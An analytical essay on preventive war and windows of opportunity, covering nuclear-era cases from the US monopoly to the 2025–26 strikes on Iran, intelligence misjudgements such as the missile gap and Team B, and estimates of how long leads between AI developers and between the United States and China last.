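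*A "Wasting Asset"* (Trachtenberg 1988) shows that American officials took the idea of preventive war seriously in private. NSC 68, a policy paper of April 1950, predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 200 bombs by the middle of 1954. It rejected preventive war and recommended a rapid military build-up. In 1954 a study group that advised the country's military chiefs suggested considering a deliberate war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious threat. Matthew Ridgway, the head of the army, objected that this would violate American principles. President Eisenhower, who had worried in a 1953 letter about being driven to war, approved a policy at the end of 1954 that ruled out preventive war.

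American leaders had several reasons for holding back. Many found starting a war morally repugnant. The advantage was also smaller than it looked. In 1947 the country had about a dozen bombs, and nobody was confident that these could stop the Soviet army from occupying western Europe. The monopoly did not even prevent the Soviet Union from blockading Berlin in 1948. By the time the United States had enough bombs to destroy the Soviet Union, the Soviet Union had some too, and America's allies in Europe were within easy reach.

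Trachtenberg finds that the changing balance mainly affected how much risk the government would take in other disputes. In the winter of 1950–51, officials thought the United States was not ready for a general war, so they were reluctant to extend the Korean War into China. The arsenal grew from about 300 bombs in 1950 to more than 1,000 in 1953, and the government became more willing to threaten escalation. A study that counted only attacks would miss this effect.

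### Cuba in 1962

The Soviet Union was the weaker side in 1962, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, tried to close the gap quickly by putting missiles in Cuba. Only a few dozen Soviet missiles could reach the United States from Soviet territory, and the American government had announced in October 1961 that the United States was well ahead. But the Soviet Union had plenty of shorter-range missiles that could hit much of the United States from Cuba, and moving them there would be far faster and cheaper than building new long-range missiles. Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion, and historians disagree about which motive mattered more.

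The plan depended on secrecy. If the United States had learned of it early, it could have stopped the ships or destroyed the sites before any missile was ready. Khrushchev meant to announce the missiles once they were in place, when an attack on them would be much more dangerous. An American spy plane photographed the sites on 14 October, before the work was complete.

This gave President Kennedy a very short window, since more missiles were nearing readiness each day. His military chiefs recommended air strikes followed by an invasion. But the air force could not promise to destroy every missile, and Kennedy feared that the Soviet Union would respond with a nuclear attack or by seizing West Berlin. He ordered a naval blockade instead. Khrushchev removed the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a private one to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

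Khrushchev's attempt to escape a position of weakness gave the United States a stronger reason to attack than it had before. The Cuban missile crisis is also one of the few cases in which a government had to decide within days whether to strike forces that might soon be able to hit its cities with nuclear weapons. The possibility that a few missiles would survive a strike was enough to make Kennedy look for an alternative.

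### China in the 1960s

The United States and the Soviet Union each considered attacking China's nuclear programme. Kennedy feared that a Chinese bomb would let China dominate its neighbours. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show that in July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether Khrushchev would take action against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested. American officials also discussed raids by saboteurs from Taiwan, and Fuhrmann reports that their options included tactical nuclear weapons.

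A 1964 State Department study concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack, which would probably only delay the programme. American intelligence was unsure it had found all the important sites. On 15 September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack by the United States alone, though they were willing to discuss joint action with the Soviet Union. China tested its first bomb a month later.

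In this case officials saw that the window was closing and decided they could tolerate what would follow. A study that measured only whether China was growing stronger would have classified this as a case with a strong motive for war.

By 1969 China had a small nuclear arsenal. In March Chinese and Soviet troops fought over an island in the Ussuri river, on their border. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear facilities. The Nixon administration made it known that it opposed such an attack. In September the Soviet and Chinese prime ministers met at Beijing airport, and border talks began the next month.

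It is still unclear whether the Soviet government was preparing an attack or only wanted China to believe that it was. A bluff would have been a sensible way to bring China to the talks, and it would have left much the same evidence as a real plan. If the plan was real, the Soviet government had reasons to drop it. It could not be sure of destroying every Chinese weapon, and it risked a long war with a country of about 800 million people.

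### Israel and Iraq in 1981

Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, believed that Iraq would use the Osiraq reactor to make nuclear bombs and that Israel would not survive them. After Israel attacked the reactor, he said that Saddam Hussein would have produced "three, four, five bombs" and that another Holocaust would have followed. Fuhrmann traces this fear partly to Iraq's part in the wars against Israel in 1948 and 1973. Israel had considered an attack for years and had asked Iran to join one in 1977. Iran showed no interest until Iraq invaded it in 1980. Iran then bombed the reactor but did little damage.

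Begin thought that Israel had to bomb the reactor before it started running, because bombing it afterwards could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. He also faced an election at the end of June and doubted that his opponent would order the attack. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 7 June, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

Conditions were unusually good for an attacker. Iraq had one essential facility, it was already fighting Iran, and it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Even so, the raid's benefits are uncertain. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, monitored it, which should have made it hard to use for weapons. Afterwards Iraq began a larger secret programme to enrich uranium. In the Gulf War ten years later, the United States did not bomb some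 Iraqi nuclear sites because it did not know where they were, or even that they existed.

### Iran since 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States soon joined. In twelve days they destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating (Murphy 2026, *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*). Both governments argued that Iran was getting too close to being able to make a nuclear weapon. The IAEA said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme, but it estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, a short step from the roughly 90 percent used in weapons. With further enrichment, this would be enough for ten bombs.

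The attackers were also responding to a window of opportunity. In the previous year Israel had greatly weakened Iran's air defences and its Lebanese ally, Hezbollah. Iran could expect to repair some of this damage, so attacking later would probably be more dangerous, whatever happened to the nuclear programme.

Years earlier, Fuhrmann had warned that an attack on Iran was less likely to succeed than the one on Osiraq, because Iran had many facilities. After the June attack, Iran kept inspectors out of the bombed sites, so outsiders could no longer check what had happened to the uranium. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again on a much larger scale. ABC News' *Strait of Hormuz crossings nearly triple, Marine Traffic and Kpler data show* (2026) describes massive joint strikes on military, government and infrastructure sites. The strikes killed Iran's supreme leader,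 Ali Khamenei. The American government gave several reasons for the war, including regime change and the nuclear programme, so it is hard to treat the second attack as a simple case of preventive war.

Iran responded with missiles and drones and blocked trade through the Strait of Hormuz, which Fuhrmann had also mentioned as a possible consequence. Oil rose from about $72 a barrel before the war to about $96 in mid-November. Israel and the United States attacked despite the danger of such a response, which fits Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding that states accept substantial harm when they see a programme as a serious threat.

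Attempts to end the war have failed so far. In June 2026 the two sides signed a memorandum that would have required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium (AP, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions*, 2026). President Trump declared the ceasefire over in July (The Straits Times, *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over*, 2026). In mid-November he said that the United States did not need a deal, and the IAEA was still asking for access to an underground enrichment plant at Isfahan (CBS News, *U.N. agency pushes for access to key Iran nuclear site*). The agency did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material (The National, *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant*, 2026). The same month, Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026) described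 both possible new attacks and a possible opening for talks.

It is too early to say whether the attacks have prevented an Iranian bomb. They have destroyed much of Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but they have also made it harder for other governments to know how close Iran is to a weapon. Uncertainty about this was already one of the reasons for attacking.

### How much so few cases can prove

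Nobody has a complete list of windows. Historians write about the ones that led to a war or left a dramatic plan in the archives, and they have much better access to American archives than to Soviet or Chinese ones. Counting every plan as a near miss would exaggerate the danger, because armed forces prepare for many wars that their governments have no intention of starting. But some plans get close to being carried out, so ignoring them all would understate the danger. Indira Gandhi, for example, had approved the raid on Pakistan before India called it off.

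Motives are also hard to judge, because leaders who want a war for other reasons can present it as a necessary response to a growing threat. Begin, Tojo and Bethmann Hollweg all had other things to gain. The comparison with similar countries helps a little. Israel's different treatment of Iraq and Algeria suggests that a rival's growing power matters mainly when there is already a violent conflict.

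The record offers the least evidence on whether the threat of nuclear retaliation prevents these attacks. Israel's targets in 1981, 2007 and 2025 had no nuclear weapons. Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, when Israel had nuclear weapons, but the two sides were already at war and the missiles missed. Among the episodes in the table, the clearest cases of a nuclear power considering an attack on another's arsenal are the United States in the early 1950s and the Soviet Union in 1969, and neither attacked. But even if each had been as likely to attack as not, there would have been a one in four chance that neither did. The theory gives good reasons to think that a secure ability to retaliate makes preventive attack much less likely, and the history is consistent with it, but two cases cannot show how reliable that protection is.

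## How have analysts misjudged windows?

Governments have to estimate how fast the balance of power is shifting, and they often get it wrong. Two American alarms about Soviet missiles are unusually easy to check, because satellites and Soviet archives later showed what the Soviet Union had built.

### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the first satellite, Sputnik. That December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles in service sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. By February 1960 the agencies had cut their forecast for mid-1961 to between 140 and 200 launchers. In September 1961 they put the actual number at 10 to 25, and even this was somewhat high, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970).

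The agencies had also predicted what would later be called a window of vulnerability. They thought the Soviet Union's best opportunity would come in mid-1961, when its missiles could threaten unprotected American bases and the United States had not yet built enough hardened ones.

The analysts knew a good deal about the missile itself from monitoring its test flights, but very little about how many the Soviet Union was building. Sherman Kent, who led the office that drafted the estimates, wrote in February 1961 that he would rather have given no numbers, but that the threat was too important to leave them out. The analysts therefore reasoned that the Soviet Union was probably building many missiles, because it was able to and had much to gain from them. They did not count the lack of firm evidence of launch sites against the forecast, because they could observe so little of the country.

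The Soviet government had apparently decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of these cumbersome missiles and to develop a smaller one. British analysts made more accurate estimates from much the same raw intelligence, which suggests that the Americans' assumptions partly caused their error. The British did less well with medium-range missiles, so their method was not better in general.

Better evidence arrived in 1961. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, describes successful Corona spy satellite flights that summer and documents from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West. Many of the suspected launch areas turned out to contain no intercontinental missiles. Satellites later helped to stabilise the arms race. But they work best on large objects such as launch sites, and progress inside an AI laboratory is much harder to see.

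Several groups gained from the high estimates. The Air Force wanted a larger budget, and in November 1959 its intelligence chief predicted 250 Soviet missiles by mid-1961 and 800 by mid-1963, according to Weapons and Warfare. A note in the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) shows that the Air Force still dissented in September 1961, putting the number at about 50 launchers, rising to 250 by mid-1963. The Army often dissented in favor of lower numbers. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, although the CIA's director had briefed him on the differing estimates that July. Khrushchev could threaten the West with missiles he did not have. President Eisenhower doubted the gap, partly because of U-2 spy plane photographs, but he kept them secret and so could not convince his critics.

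None of this shows that the analysts lied. They shared their evidence, invited dissents and consulted 40 outside experts on missiles. But the estimates were secret, so the public heard alarming figures without learning how little evidence supported them.

### Nitze and Team B

By the mid-1970s some Americans were tired of such warnings. At a U.S. congressional hearing, one sceptic complained of having heard for years about "gaps that never materialized".

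In January 1976 Paul Nitze published an article in *Foreign Affairs* comparing the forces that the United States and the Soviet Union would each have left after attacking the other's missiles. He predicted an immense Soviet lead within a decade in throw-weight, the total weight that a country's missiles can deliver. That July he told Jimmy Carter, then a presidential candidate, that by the mid-1980s American retaliation might kill only 4.5 percent of the Soviet population. *The Nitze Scenario* recounts that Harold Brown, later Carter's defence secretary, was among the advisers who objected that this was a worst case and relied on doubtful assumptions about Soviet civil defence.

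Also in 1976, CIA director George H. W. Bush let a panel of outsiders, called Team B, examine the same intelligence as the government's own analysts. Nitze advised the panel. In *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), Team B accused the government's analysts of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. The panel concluded that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war, and that the threat might peak between 1980 and 1983.

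NIPP's *From the Archives* (2025), from an American defence think tank, still defends these criticisms, and mirror-imaging is a real danger. But an analyst can know that Soviet leaders might think differently without knowing what they think. Team B's organisers deliberately chose people known for a more sombre view of the Soviet threat, and gave them at most twelve weeks. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* credited Team B with some valid technical criticisms but found that its panel on Soviet objectives represented only one segment of opinion. The panel also did not try to compare Soviet forces with American ones, which is necessary to show that a window exists.

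### The arithmetic of the silos

The alarm rested on a simple calculation. Suppose the Soviet Union aims two warheads at each of the 1,000 Minuteman silos, and each warhead has a 0.7 chance of destroying its silo. A silo survives only if both warheads fail, and the chance of this is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, so about 90 silos survive.

The result depends heavily on the 0.7, which in turn depends on accuracy. Engineers measure accuracy by the radius of the circle within which half the warheads land. If this radius is C, and a warhead destroys any silo within a distance R, its chance of success is:

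1 − 0.5^((R/C)²)

American analysts thought that the improved Soviet missiles of the late 1970s had a C of 220 to 280 metres. Podvig found in the Soviet archives that Soviet planners put it at 350 to 400 metres. Suppose a warhead with a C of 250 metres had a 0.7 chance of destroying its target, which makes R about 330 metres. With a C of 375 metres, the same warhead's chance would be only about 0.415.

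| Chance of destruction per warhead | Silos surviving out of 1,000 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 17 | American projection for 1988, made in 1978 |
| 0.70 | 90 | The example above |
| 0.50 | 250 | A less successful attack |
| 0.415 | About 340 | The example above, with a C of 375 metres |

Some American analysts saw the uncertainty at the time. The Congressional Budget Office's *Counterforce Issues for the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (1978) estimated that Soviet missiles accurate to 600 feet (about 180 metres) could destroy over 90 percent of the American missiles, but with a 5 percent chance that 250 would survive instead of 100. If accuracy was no better than 1,200 to 1,500 feet, the attack would destroy only about 40 to 60 percent. Sending many more warheads would not have helped much, because the first explosions would destroy or deflect those arriving later, an effect called fratricide.

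The calculation also left out most of the American arsenal. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983) counted about 2,150 warheads on land-based missiles and about 5,000 on submarines. Nitze himself expected a surprise attack to destroy 35 percent of the submarine missiles, mostly in port, and half the bombers. By these figures, more than 3,000 warheads would have survived at sea.

Timing caused the attacker another problem. Missiles from Soviet submarines near the American coast could reach bomber bases sooner than missiles from the Soviet Union could reach the silos. If the Soviet Union launched everything at once, the bases would be hit more than a quarter of an hour before the silos, and the president could launch the Minutemen in that time. If it delayed the submarine missiles so that everything arrived together, the bombers on alert would have time to take off. The commission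 concluded that having both bombers and silos made each safer than it would be alone.

### Where to put the MX

The United States was developing the MX, a missile that would carry ten warheads and be accurate enough to destroy Soviet silos. It planned to build 200 but needed somewhere safe to put them. Nitze had suggested moving missiles at random among a larger number of cheap shelters. Carter adopted a version of this in 1979, with 200 missiles and 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah. An attacker who didn't know which shelters were occupied would need at least 4,600 warheads to be sure of hitting every missile. But the scheme needed so much land that local people opposed it, and the Soviet Union might have been able to add warheads as cheaply as the United States could add shelters.

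Reagan dropped the shelters in 1981. The next year his government proposed putting 100 missiles in silos so close together that fratricide would protect them. Nobody understood fratricide well enough to be confident this would work, and Congress withheld the money for production. Officials also considered underground trenches, deep bunkers and aircraft on constant patrol.

In January 1983 Reagan asked a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, to find a solution. In April it recommended putting 100 MX missiles in the Minuteman silos whose vulnerability had caused the alarm. For the longer term, it proposed a small missile with one warhead, which would be a less tempting target.

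The commission still believed that the Soviet Union could probably destroy almost all the silos, but it thought this mattered much less because submarines and bombers would survive. It also had political reasons, as it feared that cancelling the MX after spending $5 billion would make the country look irresolute. In a 1983 article on the Belfer Center's website, Steven Miller wrote that earlier panels had looked for a technical solution, while this one mainly sought a compromise.

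The compromise carried its own risk. In 1978 the Congressional Budget Office had warned that MX missiles in silos would be both threatening and vulnerable, giving the Soviet Union a strong reason to strike first in a crisis. The commission replied that 100 missiles would not carry enough warheads to attack every Soviet silo. The plan eventually shrank to 50 missiles, according to Zwart (2012). The window of vulnerability had largely disappeared as a political issue before the United States deployed any MX missiles.

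### Would a president have backed down?

Nitze's defenders had a better argument than calculations of how many missile silos would survive a Soviet attack. In his scenario, American submarines survive, but Soviet leaders take more risks elsewhere because they doubt that a president would use the submarines against Soviet cities. The Congressional Budget Office also accepted that a threat to destroy Soviet cities might not be credible while American cities were intact.

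The political scientist Robert Jervis answered in 1980 that an advantage in missiles would bring political gains only if a war stayed limited to attacks on weapons. Soviet leaders could not count on this and would lose their cities if they were wrong. Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, reports a similar objection from other critics, who thought Soviet leaders would have to consider retaliation extremely likely.

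Nitze saw the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 as proof that he was right. *The Nitze Scenario* argues that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, more likely acted because he feared a pro-American government on his border and thought that good relations with the West were already over. Soviet planners also knew how inaccurate their missiles were, so they had little reason for the confidence Nitze attributed to them. Nitze's warnings could still have helped create the weakness they described if an American president had believed in the Soviet advantage and backed down.

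Soviet archives suggest that the Soviet Union had a worse problem with its own silos. American analysts thought the silos could withstand pressures of 5,000 pounds per square inch or more, but the strongest could withstand 1,500, and about 40 percent could withstand no more than 150. Podvig estimates that about 300 Soviet land-based missiles would have survived an American first strike in 1979, roughly 40 percent fewer than American intelligence believed, and that the number then fell.

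He also argues that the Soviet government mainly wanted to be able to retaliate. It spent heavily on mobile missiles and on electronics that could survive a nuclear attack, and it did not deploy guided warheads that would have been far more accurate. This evidence about intentions is weaker than the evidence about accuracy, because a force that can survive an attack is also useful to a government that plans to strike first. Leitenberg reports that Soviet plans called for preemption until at least 1968, and apparently until 1975.

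### Four recurring errors

Both alarms relied on counting only one part of each side's forces. Leitenberg quotes Henry Kissinger's estimate that in 1962 the Soviet Union had 60 or 70 truly strategic weapons while the United States had about 2,000. A comparison of missiles alone left out hundreds of American bombers.

Analysts also treated capability as intent. During the missile gap, they assumed the Soviet Union would build the missiles it could build. In 1981–82, analysts predicted about 10,000 warheads on Soviet land-based missiles by 1988, although Soviet plans from around 1970 had called for 6,200 to 6,500. Podvig attributes the Soviet build-up mainly to the inertia of the arms industry.

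The silo calculations assumed performance that nobody had tested. The Soviet test flights that Podvig examined covered about 6,300 km, but a missile aimed at an American silo would have had to fly 8,000 to 9,000 km. Neither country had ever launched hundreds of missiles at once.

Many calculations also ignored countermeasures by assuming that the missiles under attack would stay in their silos. This error was worse in the 1970s than during the missile gap, when analysts at least expected hardened American bases to end the danger soon.

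### Noticing a real shift too late

Analysts can also miss a real change. In July 1949 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most probably test its first atomic bomb in mid-1953 and could not do so before mid-1950. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. The analysts had underestimated how much uranium it could obtain, and they did not know how much its spies had learned about the American design. They had expected the American lead to last about eight years from the first American test, but it lasted four. A follower that can copy the leader needs much less time than one that has to invent everything itself.

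The Soviet government did not announce the test, but the United States learned of it within days because an Air Force patrol plane collected radioactive dust over the Pacific. These patrols had begun only recently. Without them, American leaders might have kept planning as if they still had a nuclear monopoly.

An error in one direction may also encourage the opposite error. After the missile gap turned out not to exist, American estimates of the Soviet missile force in the mid-1960s were generally too low, and by 1970 that force had grown to more than 1,200 intercontinental missiles. Team B was right to criticise these underestimates, but it overcorrected.

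## How long does a lead in AI last?

The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. Most measured leads in AI at the end of 2026 are between two and seven months, depending on the developers and skills compared.

Researchers usually compare closed models, which people can use only through the company that made them, with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Researchers can run the same tests on both, so the lag is fairly easy to measure.

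### How far behind are the followers?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding the day a public closed model first matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

The lag had been only 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November. Measured this way, the lag grows by one day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model, and then it drops, so a figure from a single day can mislead by a month or more. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into its own index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

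These figures may understate how far behind the followers are, because developers can train their models, deliberately or not, on public tests. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* used 17 sets of tests and found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones.

The lag also seems to be somewhat longer in hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compares models on a version of Epoch's index that covers only cybersecurity. The leading open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that this put it between OpenAI's best models of March and April, which scored 157 and 162. They warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

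Other estimates of the hacking lag are a little shorter. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, count about five months between Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggests the lag has broadly held since then. Claude Mythos 5 dates from June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro about four months later, in October.

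AISI has also measured how much can change from one model to the next. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, while its two successors broke in during every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra typically took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

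The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models extra access. The test also compared only OpenAI's own models, so it does not measure a lead over other developers. But it shows how much a developer could gain by being one generation ahead.

### Turning months into capability

The difference in capability that a lag represents depends on how fast models are improving. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Most of the tasks involve software. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

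If leader and follower are on the same curve, the ratio between their time horizons is:

2^(lag / doubling time)

If task horizons double every 3.6 months, a leader's horizon is about 1.8 times as long as that of a follower three months behind (2^(3/3.6)), and about 3.5 times as long as that of a follower 6.5 months behind (2^(6.5/3.6)). Kinniment and colleagues put the longest horizon of any public model at up to 27 hours. A follower three months behind such a model would manage tasks of about 15 hours, and one 6.5 months behind, about 8 hours.

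The second calculation is rougher than the first because it applies a doubling time for software to a lag in hacking. Both also depend on the choice of doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives three others for different periods.

| Doubling time | Basis | Ratio for a 3-month lag | Ratio for a 6.5-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | Models since 2019 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 131 days | Models since 2023 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
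| 3.6 months | November 2026 estimate | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 89 days | Models since 2024 | 2.0 | 4.7 |

Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) makes the same conversion with a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, and gets a ratio of 1.74. With METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the ratio would be 2.3.

METR's estimate of the rate of AI progress is more reliable than its estimate for any single model. In January it put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, but the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 170 to 729 minutes. The uncertainty grew as models improved. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for the next version, Opus 4.6. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated how long the others would take.

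In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, which would keep the ratio for a three-month lag between about 1.7 and 1.9. But individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so anyone comparing two models' horizons directly could easily miss a 1.8-fold lead or find one that did not exist.

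### Why the ratio does not measure power

The same ratio between time horizons can represent a small improvement at one time and a large one at another. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model with 1.8 times the time horizon of another is therefore not 1.8 times as capable in any general sense.

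METR also measures time horizons on tasks that a computer can usually mark as right or wrong. It has begun testing models on work that needs more judgement, such as designing new evaluations of AI. Its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The investor Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI does far worse on real work than on tests. He used METR's trend to estimate the length of tasks that the best models of September could complete 80 percent of the time, and got 26.7 hours. This was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own research work, which would be about 12 minutes. The true difference could be much smaller, because Naam had to reconstruct the METR figure from Epoch's index and some of the real tasks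 may have been impossible for anyone. If he is even roughly right, a ratio of 1.8 might mean a difference of minutes in practice.

But a small lead in general ability can make a large difference to a particular task. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra always did, and a ratio of time horizons can't describe that difference. A model that trails the leaders can also be dangerous. GLM-5.3 was months behind the best closed models when Epoch's researchers used it to build working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each.

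Military and economic power also depend on things these tests don't measure, such as how many copies of a model a country can run, what its factories can make, and how well its rivals can defend themselves. Comparing countries only by their models' time horizons would repeat the mistake of comparing nuclear forces only by their land-based missiles.

### Public and unreleased models

All the lags above compare models that the public can use or download, but companies finish models before releasing them. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra about a week before OpenAI launched it. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and to everyone else on 13 October. The full delays between finishing and releasing these models were longer, because the models must have existed for some time before outsiders saw them.

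Anthropic's unreleased models appear to be far enough ahead to change estimates of its progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that including recent internal models raises the company's estimated rate of progress from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate.

This is the most uncertain of the gaps. Outsiders can't estimate it reliably or even tell which way it distorts the other comparisons. The real lead is longer than the public one if the leader is holding back a stronger model, and shorter if the follower is.

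### Company against company

The leading American companies are very close. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored 169 on Epoch's general index, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. Since January, a gap of eight points on this index has corresponded to a lag of about four months, so Fable 5.2's five-point lead amounts to perhaps two and a half months. Fable 5.2 was still ahead on the scale that Raschka used on 3 December, after OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra.

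Even the order of the companies is uncertain when their scores are close. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the November issue of *The Epoch Brief*, estimate a 72 percent chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. A single release can also change the order. Google's best score rose from 157 to 166 between early September and mid-October, although the earlier score came from a Flash model, one of its smaller, cheaper models.

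### The United States against China

Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, about three months further behind than China's Kimi. Most of Ergo's lag cannot have anything to do with China, so the lag between open and closed models is not the same as the lag between China and the United States. People often treat them as the same because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American.

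Claude Fable 5.1 came out at the start of September. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, before it published the weights, so the lag between the two releases was only one to two months. The lag might be longer if measured by private tests or hacking ability. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, and outsiders know even less about those than about unreleased American ones.

The American lead in computing power is much larger. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022 about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. New capacity is doubling about every nine months worldwide. If China's stock grew at that rate, it would reach the present American level in a little over two years.

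China's best models are therefore much closer to the American ones than one would expect from its supply of chips. One likely reason is that a follower needs fewer chips to reach a known result than the leader needed to discover it. But chips also determine how many copies of a model a country can run at once, so two countries with equally good models could get very different amounts of work from them.

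### What shortens a lead

A follower can skip most of the research if the leader publishes its methods. Nearly all large language models are based on the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Companies have since become more secretive, but rivals can still see from a new model what is possible, so they waste less effort on approaches that will fail.

Rivals can also learn from the model itself through *distillation*, which means training their own model on its answers. In January 2025, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing this. A company can block suspicious accounts, but to earn money from its models, it has to let customers ask them questions.

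Theft could shorten a lead much more abruptly, because someone who stole the weights of a leading model would have the same model, given enough chips to run it. The thief would not necessarily know how to build the next one, so the lead might grow again. Researchers who change employers, by contrast, bring knowledge that is useful for future models but can't legally bring the current one.

### What lengthens a lead

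The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China partly to preserve its lead. Chinese companies got around this by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

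The rule is too new for any measurement to show its effect. According to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. A company that was three months behind at one release and then released nothing for a year would be fifteen months behind by the end of that year. Other Chinese companies might overtake it in the meantime, so the country's lag could grow by less.

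Secrecy also preserves a lead. Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its internal data in 2026 but then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that this information "could accelerate other AI developers".

Releasing a model to only a few customers is a milder form of secrecy. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview so that trusted defenders could use it first, and those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 appeared. Limited release also makes distillation harder. But rivals then know less about the leader's position and may overestimate its lead.

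### Can a small lead compound?

AI now does part of the research that produces better AI, so a leader might use its AI to extend its lead. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 had been about twice as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the speedup.

Suppose a company is three months ahead of its rival and then doubles its pace for a year, while the rival's pace stays the same. The leader does 24 months' worth of work and the rival does 12, so the lead grows to 15 months. If the leader worked at 1.3 times its old pace, the lead would grow to about 7 months, and at 3 times, to 27.

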